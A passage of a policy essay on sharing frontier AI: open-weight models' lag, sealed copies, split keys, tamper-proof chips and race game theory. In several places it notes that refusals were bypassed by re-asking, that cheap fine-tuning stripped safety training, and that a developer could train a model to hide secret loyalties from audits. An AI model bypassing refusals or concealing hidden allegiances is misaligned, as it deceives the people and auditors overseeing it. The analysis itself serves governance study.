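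Even a legal ban may not end the use of an open model. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese summary of Mozilla's report, notes in a passage on Chinese models that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services. Companies there barred staff from using the services but kept running the weights themselves.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits. Users can keep their data from the developer, and the developer can't change or retire the model they depend on. An opposition party could therefore use an open model to investigate a ministry without the ministry's AI supplier reading the party's questions. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

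A court could do more if the government itself used an open model. If a ministry claimed that software had picked a defendant out of a million tax records, the court's expert could repeat the search with the ministry's records and the same version of the model. But if the ministry rented a closed model, the court would learn very little about it by studying an open one.

Most open models are only partly open to inspection. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An auditor checking a model for a secret loyalty may need that account and the training code.

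### Who defends openness, and what they sell

The most prominent defender of open release is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In an essay of 10 August 2026, he warned against letting a few people, companies or governments, or "AI itself", control superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He also objected to the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power" (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

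PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", though advertising pays for Meta's AI. A company that earns its money from advertising loses relatively little by giving a model away, and a free model undercuts rivals that sell access. Zuckerberg also wants officials to tolerate distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), which mostly helps developers that are behind.

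Chipmakers and cloud companies have a different interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in July that open models "enable sovereignty", Fortune (2026) reports. He was sharing Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since people can breach or misuse them. Even Anthropic opposed blanket bans on open weights, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

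Canada's 2026 AI strategy treats open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). China has made open source part of its "AI Plus" initiative and its latest five-year plan, @IT reports. China, by contrast, would gain if other countries came to depend on it. The Indian Express editorial *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* notes that whichever country supplies the default models could also shape technical standards. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wants the centre of open development to stay in the United States.

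This suggests that these companies and governments will publish models only as long as it suits them, but it doesn't make the argument for openness wrong.

### How far open models trail

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early analysis, Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. He thought that in the long term it could stop a small group from monopolising advanced AI, but that publishing code and science could also leave the leading developer less time to make its system safe. Openness about safety methods and goals seemed to him easier to defend.

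Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, he finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well on an index built for comparisons over time. Several flagship open models released since 2024 were two to six months behind on the day they came out. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, but its lag had grown to 93 days, because the lag increases daily until a better open model comes out.

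| What the test measures | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (177 for the best American one) | Raschka |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capability, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
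| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The range in AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer such simulations.

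The cyber gap may have widened since then. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

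### What a few months are worth

A lag of four months matters less when a court or parliament reviews a decision after the fact. If a judge takes up a ministry's decision eight months later, the best open model will probably be better than any model the ministry could have rented when it made the decision. The lag matters much more in an ongoing contest. A governing party with four months' sole use of a model that was better at political strategy could win an election before anyone caught up. A parliament that relies on open models to defend its network would also face attackers with tools half a year newer.

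How much a lag is worth also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If a capability doubles every D months, a follower who is L months behind faces a leader 2^(L/D) times as capable. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and closed models doubling every 5.5 months, the leader can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. Here is the same lag with faster progress:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after a 4.4-month lag |
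|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 4.6 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |
| 2 weeks | Over 400 times |

The faster rates are illustrations. But if AI begins to do most AI research, as Forethought expects, a lag that hardly matters today could give the leader an overwhelming advantage, even if the lag stayed the same length. The lag might also shrink, since the followers would have AI researchers too, but they would have fewer chips to run them on.

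Company insiders have a head start longer than any of these lags, because the lags are counted from a closed model's public release. If a company used a model internally for three months before release, and an open model matched it four months after release, insiders would have had a seven-month head start.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of a published model can't monitor or recall it. This is the main attraction for a country that fears another June cut-off, but it is also the main objection for anyone worried about pathogens or cyberattacks, because a mistaken release can't be undone. Refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times.

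A model copy that cannot be revoked can also strengthen a ruler. When a ministry runs an open model, no supplier can insist on access for parliament or suspend the ministry's account, and nobody outside the ministry receives its logs. If the ministry has a data centre and the opposition has a few laptops, open release helps the ministry more.

According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models does not so far cover open ones, though one might expect governments to review these most closely because their release cannot be undone.

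### A free model still needs chips

Kimi K3, released in July, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla's setup for running it uses 64 or more AI chips, though a leaner setup needs eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A town council or local newspaper with modest hardware is therefore much further behind than the usual four-month gap.

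Smaller institutions can run some open models on their own computers or use a cloud host. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. That might be enough for a committee's research staff, but hardly for a whole parliament. Many cloud companies also host open models, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. A customer who has a dispute with one host can move the same model to another, which nobody can do with a closed model whose developer has cut them off. But a foreign government would want at least one host outside the United States, because the US government could order all the American hosts to stop serving it.

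Running an AI model can be cheap when someone else owns the hardware. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Still, open release gives everyone the same model without changing who owns the chips to run it. Whoever has the most chips gains the most, and a president's office is likely to have more of them than the legislature.

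### When developers stop releasing

Meta shows how a developer's openness can change. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released its new Muse Spark model as a closed product. It published the small Muse Glimmer in August and an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. Three days earlier, according to AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), it had announced two more advanced models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which stayed closed.

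Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The same article contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta's policy is now to share an older model, which is useful to a parliament but leaves Meta's executives with a better one.

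Funding is another reason to doubt that releases will continue. Open models handle about a third of AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla. Developers therefore need other money to pay for training, such as Meta's advertising revenue or investment from people hoping to profit later, and that funding may stop as training gets more expensive.

Developers also have the most reason to stop releasing models openly when a model would most affect the balance of power. A company whose AI could speed up AI research would probably gain more by using it itself than by releasing it, and a government would be tempted to forbid the release. China supports open models while it is behind, but might not if it took the lead. The four-month lag of past years is therefore weak evidence of how far open models would trail in the most important case. Existing copies would keep working, so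 every government would still have the last open model released, but those relying on it would fall further behind each month.

American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that in exchange they commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule. Parliaments and small states could then plan for the next release. But each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, and the models best at hacking, which could give a president the greatest advantage over everyone else, would be among the most likely to fail.

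## How access can be shared without losing control of the model

Publishing a model's weights reassures a country that fears another cut-off, because nobody can then switch the model off, but it also lets anyone copy the model, which a developer that fears theft wants to prevent. Monitored access prevents copying but leaves the country exposed to a cut-off. Engineers have proposed several ways to satisfy both the country and the developer. If one of them worked, people who want to share frontier AI and people who want to restrict it would disagree much less.

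| Arrangement | Whom the parties have to trust | What a cheat could still do | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for vetted users | The operator and its government | Read users' requests, close an account, or lend one to an outsider | Yes |
| A sealed copy in the recipient's territory | The maker of the secure chips | Take the machines apart to get at the weights | Partly, for business customers |
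| Weights under a split key | Most of the key-holders, and whoever runs the unlocked model | Keep an unencrypted copy | Yes for stored files, but not for a frontier model in use |
| Chips that enforce agreed limits | The chips' designers, factories and inspectors | Tamper with a few chips, or use chips outside the scheme | No, only some of the parts |

### Accounts for vetted users

With monitored access, the operator checks who its users are and lets fewer of them use the more dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow open weights for less capable systems but not for the most capable ones, on the grounds that a host that keeps the weights closed can still update a model's safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model.

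Users can cheat too, especially if the operator allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the customer's own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undermined the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that OpenAI hosted. Newer services may be harder to abuse, but a parliament that wants a model adapted to its own laws and language would be asking for this kind of access. The operator could do the fine-tuning itself, but parliament would then depend on the operator even more.

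### A sealed copy on the recipient's soil

A developer could instead put a copy of the model in Ottawa that the Canadian government can use but not open. The main tool is confidential computing, which protects data inside a secure area of a processor while the processor works on it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Priorities* that a closed model could run this way on a customer's own servers while the developer kept control of the weights.

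The weights would arrive encrypted. The chips would send the developer a signed report, called an attestation, to prove that they were genuine and running the agreed software. The developer would then send the decryption key to the secure area, and the staff in Ottawa would see only the model's answers. The same protection could hide their questions from the developer.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a sealed copy of a model could give another state "irrevocable private black box access". An ally should check how irrevocable that access is, which depends on where the key is kept. Suppose Canada holds a sealed copy. If its chips must get the key from the developer each time they restart, the developer could withhold it after a power cut and Canada would lose the model. If the key stays in the Canadian machines, the model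 can keep working through a dispute, but the developer can't withdraw it after discovering a dangerous flaw.

Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the security of Nvidia's H100 depends on keys fused into the chip at the factory. An ally trying to rely less on an American developer would still have to rely on Nvidia, which is also American.

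The developer's main worry is that the host owns the building and can take the machines apart at leisure. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that even on hardware with confidential computing, someone with physical access could read unencrypted weights from a chip's memory. Intel's SGX, an earlier confidential computing system, suffered repeated attacks.

Microsoft and OpenAI are working to make confidential computing usable for running models day to day, as are Amazon and Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues consider the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. In April 2026 Ansari reported that existing versions could not protect a model spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. This limit rules out the largest models, including Kimi K3.

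A more drastic approach is to build the weights permanently into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that each run a single model, about ten times as fast as ordinary AI chips. An ally could keep such a chip running for as long as the hardware lasted, but repairing the model's safeguards or switching to a better model would require shipping new chips.

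### A key in five pieces

A sealed copy still leaves one party in charge of the key. The parties could instead divide the key, as MacAskill proposes for his joint project. For example, the president's office, the legislature, the supreme court, an allied government and an independent auditor could each hold one piece, with any three pieces enough to unlock the model. Two holders acting together could then neither unlock the model nor stop the other three from using it.

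Small numbers show how hiding a key on a curve works. Let the key be the number 7, and hide it in the curve y = 7 + 2x + x², which has the height 7 where x is 0. The five holders receive the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind. If the first, third and fifth holders meet, they can calculate its height at zero:

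(15 × 10 − 10 × 22 + 3 × 42) / 8 = 7

The first two holders know only the heights 10 and 15. They can draw a curve through those points from any starting height, so 7 looks no likelier to them than any other number. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that the pieces give away nothing at all.)

In general, if there are n holders and any k can unlock the model, it takes n − k + 1 of them to block it. The choice of k decides which danger the parties fear more:

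| Pieces needed, out of five | Fewest holders who can unlock | Fewest who can block | Pieces the group can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If the president's party controls the legislature and he appoints the auditor, he may in practice have three pieces.

The bigger weakness, as in MacAskill's project, is that the split key protects the model only while it is locked. Whoever runs the unlocked model could keep a copy. The developer also had the unencrypted weights before the key was divided, and the other holders can't verify that it deleted them. Anyone with an unencrypted copy could use the model without permission from the holders of the five key pieces.

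*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes using a secret key to guard particular knowledge and skills rather than a whole model. Everyone could download the same file, and the key would rearrange its weights to unlock them. A parliament could then use the public version freely, while a few laboratories could also use the guarded skills. But the key is far smaller than the model, so it is easier to smuggle out. If it leaked, everyone who had downloaded the file could use the guarded skills, and no one could lock them again.

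### Using a model that nobody has in full

Sharing access would be safer if the parties could run the model without ever assembling it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists three ways to do this. The parties can each hold different parts of the model, compute jointly on scrambled shares of every weight, or compute with weights that stay encrypted throughout.

The simplest method is for each party to hold a different part of the model. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), several servers each run some of the model's layers and pass their results along. Nobody can put the whole model together as long as one server stays honest. The dishonest servers might still train a replacement for the part they lack. Martic, Leike and colleagues tested how much training this would take for someone who already had the training data in *Scaling shared model governance via model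 splitting* (2018). The difficulty depended less on the size of the missing part than on its type and location in the model. They concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive. Frontier models are very expensive to train, but the experiments used image classifiers and game-playing systems.

*CryptGPU* (2021) splits a model's weights into shares held by three parties, who can compute an answer together without any party learning the weights from its own share. It assumes that all three follow the protocol, even if they are curious about each other's data, but rival governments might not follow it.

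Encrypted calculation already works on a small scale. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) fits a statistical model to patient data from several sites, and the totals stay unreadable unless every site helps to decrypt them. The results match those of an unencrypted calculation almost exactly. But the model has only a handful of numbers to estimate, and a frontier model has vastly more. Any one site can also stop the whole calculation by refusing to help.

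### Chips that enforce an agreement

The most ambitious proposal is to build the rules into the chips. In a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and colleagues describe devices they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case beside a "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything that went in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

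The guarantee processor could block the training of a model above an agreed size, or let a model run only on approved machines with its safeguards in place. It could also require signatures from several governments before a large training run, much as two officers must turn keys to launch a missile. Ansari classes the signature requirement as speculative because no prototype exists. Nobody has settled what should happen if one government doesn't reply.

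Chip makers already have some of the parts, including fused keys and counters that record how much work a chip does. Ansari cites an estimate that metering to count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough data centres. If the leading chip firms began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even then, anyone with enough older chips could avoid the metering by using those.

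Every government would also have to trust the design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Planting such weaknesses would be harder in an open design that rivals examine together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that separate parties could make the guarantee processor and the case. Two rival blocs could also each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed.

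Inspecting a sample of devices is much better at stopping a secret training project, which needs many chips, than at protecting a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one device in every thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But Aarne and Petrie also warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

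### Who reads the logs

The operator's ability to see its users' questions is a bigger problem when the user is a government. If a German ministry uses an American model to prepare for trade talks with Washington, its questions could reveal what it would concede. A congressional committee investigating the Pentagon has the same problem if it uses a model run by a company that sells to the Pentagon. Using an open model doesn't necessarily help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) predicts that most customers will use the largest open models through cloud companies, which can also keep logs.

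An independent body could hold the logs of requests to the model and open them only when there is evidence of abuse. The key to the logs could be split among the supplier, the customer and a judge, with any two pieces needed to read them. This requires no new science, but nobody seems to offer it for frontier models. It fails if the operator can read each request as it arrives, before the log reaches the independent body.

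Confidential computing would close that gap by hiding requests from the operator altogether. It would also hide a hacker's requests, unless a filter inside the secure area checked every request and reported only the dangerous ones. Gekker and colleagues say the field still lacks monitoring tools that work within these limits, and that companies are unsure how to investigate incidents they can't see into. Better tools would not remove the whole problem because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for software flaws looks the same at the chip level whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

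The choice between privacy and monitoring can depend on how the model is used. A legislature's budget analysis could be fully private, since its misuse would hurt few people. A hacking tool needs logs even if the legislature's own security team is using it.

### Trusting a model that the recipient can't open

A recipient also has to know that the model doesn't secretly serve its maker, for example by giving an ally slightly worse advice whenever American interests are at stake. Sealing the copy makes this harder to check.

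Attestation can show that the sealed model is the same one that auditors examined. Petrie and colleagues also mention private efforts to let customers verify that nobody added a back door while fine-tuning a model. Neither check shows that the original model was free of back doors. Auditors mostly have to look for those by testing how the model behaves, and a developer can train a model to hide what it would do outside a test. Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this a very difficult open problem. Chips might be able to prove that no such training took place, but it is hard to do this without exposing the developer's secrets.

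Auditors could learn more about a model from records of its training. In one scheme Ansari describes, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same result. If the results match, they can search the data for examples that teach loyalty to the developer or its government. Ansari rates this scheme as still needing research. He also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes surprise inspections and constant monitoring for active deception. The scale's designers say this level isn't feasible yet.

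An audit today might find a clumsily hidden allegiance, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has none. An ally would do best to send its own experts to examine the weights and training records before the copy is sealed, and to repeat this for every update. It could also put important questions to models from two competing developers.

### Guarantees for the balance of power

Aarne and Petrie go beyond protecting one model and ask whether chips could stop any state from getting too far ahead. The chips could cap the computing power that goes into each model. A leading state could also place sealed copies of its best models in rival countries, with no way to take them back. Or each major bloc could have a veto over the largest new training runs. They don't expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give a state that is falling behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow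 down or share.

A chip could in theory block a new model from running until the developer had shared it. But this would be hard to do without a trusted middleman, so Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would expect each other to share, perhaps at a market price. The hardware would then keep the shared copy secure, but states would have to rely on diplomacy to get each other to share.

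They describe these guarantees as "relatively radical, speculative ideas" and give several reasons for doubt. A cap on computing power doesn't prevent states from developing better algorithms, so a state with more AI researchers could still pull ahead. The leader would also be giving up an enormous advantage, and would much rather promise only that its AI will not threaten other countries' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Checking that narrower promise could eventually mean monitoring the leader's entire research system. By the time the leader invented an unforeseen weapon, the other countries might be too weak to object.

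The chips would need regular software updates and would lock without an approved one, so a single state could use its veto to threaten to shut down everyone's data centres. Letting a majority extend the old software would prevent this. But if there were only three blocs, two could threaten to withhold the extension unless the third gave in to their demands.

One state might secretly learn to break the limits on its own chips and then veto the repair. That would leave it the only country free of the rules, which is the kind of dominance the system was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states. They think an agreement that only verifies what others are doing would probably be more stable, because everyone could respond as soon as somebody cheated.

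The same hardware might also matter within a country. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely automated military in effect controls the country, so chips that enforce a democratic chain of command could be extremely valuable. Such chips would address a danger that a parliament can't remove by having a good model of its own, but Aarne and Petrie don't know how to stop an army from swapping the restricted chip in a drone for an ordinary one.

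## Whether sharing slows or speeds a race

Even if engineers could share a model with no risk of theft, sharing it might make the race to build the next one more dangerous. Supporters of sharing think rivals have less reason to race if they are sure of getting access. Critics fear that sharing would strengthen rivals and shrink the lead that gives the front-runner time for safety work.

The same sharing deal could slow a race in some ways and speed it up in others. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when each effect is larger. Their models are far too simple to predict what a government will do, but they clarify what each side's claim depends on.

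### A race in which safety costs time

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a single number that covers its skill and resources, and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it would lose to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

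The winner's AI then works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety. If the winner chose 0.5, there is an even chance of a disaster that hits everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another winning. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

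In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is plausible because a developer can count its staff and chips without knowing how hard the problem is. The teams know only that each one's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. Capability mostly decides the race if m is large, but a team can win by cutting corners if m is small.

Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety, s, and one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, d:

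- The cut raises the team's score by d, which raises its chance of winning by d/m.
- The team's own win is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). Winning instead of a rival is therefore worth s × e, and the cut gains the team d × s × e / m.
- The team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now wins with a less safe AI. This costs it d/n.

Every team keeps cutting while the gain is larger than the cost. They stop when s × e / m equals 1/n, which gives

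s = m / (n × e)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If two teams are full enemies and m = 1, both settle at a safety of 0.5, where neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If both choose 0.6, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.006 and loses 0.005, so both cut. If both choose 0.4, the same cut gains only 0.004 and still loses 0.005, so both do better by being more careful. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team would prefer that both were more careful.

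### More racers or a shared prize

With four teams that are full enemies instead of two, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. With two teams whose enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the danger disappears. Sharing therefore raises the danger when it adds racers and lowers it when the racers share the prize. For a given m, only the product of the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) matters, so a deal that turns two racers into four adds no danger only if it also halves their enmity.

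Monitored access mostly shares the benefits of AI, because a customer can use a model in its hospitals and factories without learning how to train one. Sharing chips and know-how is more likely to turn a customer into a competitor. A joint project could reduce the number of competitors if its members gave up their own projects. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries, joint projects, and building trust among the ways to lower enmity, but they don't consider that shared technology might create a new competitor.

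The model can easily be extended to let the winner share the prize with the loser. Suppose two full enemies agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize. The loser then gets half as much as the winner keeps, which has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and both choose complete safety. If the winner gives up a quarter instead, safety falls to 0.75.

This makes sharing look like a small sacrifice, but it reduces the danger only if the racers trust the winner to share, and Justen found no way to guarantee that. If they expect the winner to keep everything, their enmity stays at 1 and the danger does not fall.

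### What rivals know about each other

Information about capabilities is the least that a developer can share, and it might seem the least likely to start a race. But Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anything. A team that learns it is weak knows that it has to cut corners to win, and two teams that learn they are level may both cut corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when m = 1:

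| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Real developers test their own models, so they know something about their own capability. Their practical choice is between secrecy, where each team knows only its own capability, and openness. Openness is never worse in this table, but it can be when skill matters more. With two teams at full enmity and m = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% under secrecy and 42% under openness. Under secrecy, adding teams can even reduce the danger. If m is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak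 team is unlikely to beat four others.

In the older model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a higher score only improves a state's chances. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory almost certain. Openness is safer than secrecy when a race is not very decisive, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble, but more dangerous when a race is highly decisive, because states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In one example with high enmity, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once an advantage of 0.1 in score gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

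The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed him. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union might have avoided the American build-up by showing how few missiles it had, but a government bluffing to look strong rarely wants to do that.

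Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in new fields, where nobody knows which idea will work, and more decisive when developers are improving existing technology. Frontier AI now looks more like the second case, since each model builds on the last. That weakens the argument for telling a rival exactly how capable the newest model is. It matters less for exchanging accident warnings or safety methods, which the United States and China have discussed, because these reveal less about who is ahead.

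The same paper gives a reason for caution about adding developers. In its basic model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a losing state may also run dangerous tests during the race. If the loser's tests matter as much as the winner's, two full enemies who don't know their capabilities choose half as much safety as in the basic model. Each lowers its own chance of winning by being careful, while half of the benefit goes to its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state that minds disaster less makes its rivals less careful too, so a new developer's attitude to safety matters as well as its skill.

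### What a lead is worth

A developer nine months ahead can spend six of them on testing and still finish first. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much caution a lead can support when everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by L and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − L, so winning is worth about s − L to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

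s = L / e

The highest level of safety the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors. If the leader is any more careful, the runner-up will cut corners and win. Between full enemies, a lead of 0.6 supports safety of 0.6. Sharing that shrinks the lead to 0.3 also halves the leader's safety, unless it halves enmity at the same time. People who defend the lead worry about shrinking it, while people who favour sharing hope to reduce enmity.

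The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing by winning more easily. A real company could use the time to earn money or start on its next AI system, so a lead allows caution but doesn't guarantee it. Amodei's September plan, which would slow AI development but keep the United States ahead, amounts to a promise to use some of the country's lead for safety.

The United States may have only a short lead over China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is long enough to test a model thoroughly, but perhaps not to solve a scientific problem that researchers have failed to solve for years.

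A bigger lead may not make every rival more cautious either. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a trailing country that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts the simple formula, in which a larger lead never makes the leader less careful. A lead over Britain is probably safe on either account, but a large lead over China might not be.

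### How a dash for the lead can provoke a rival

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that trying to win an overwhelming lead could start a war. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival long before it was finished. China might attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

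China could also steal the results, and then the United States would have paid for both countries' programmes. Better security would make theft harder but give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop a United States project to build superintelligence. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but its electricity use, construction and purchases would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself. That requires a very close race, in which neither country would have the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety.

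This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman don't try to prove either. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as earlier technologies did, other countries can keep up and no country has a reason to bomb a data centre. China has already tolerated an American lead in frontier models for years. The argument is therefore much stronger against a crash programme to build superintelligence than against the ordinary commercial lead of a few months.

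Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some scholars expect countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might still act quickly in a crisis. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American leaders who talk as if China were bent on racing could help create the rival they fear.

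Ordinary sharing probably wouldn't remove this kind of fear. If the United States gave China monitored access to an American superintelligence, it could still use the system against China and close China's accounts. China would need something Washington couldn't take back, or confidence that nobody was building such a system. Katzke and Futerman favour restraint on both sides.

### When it pays to hold back

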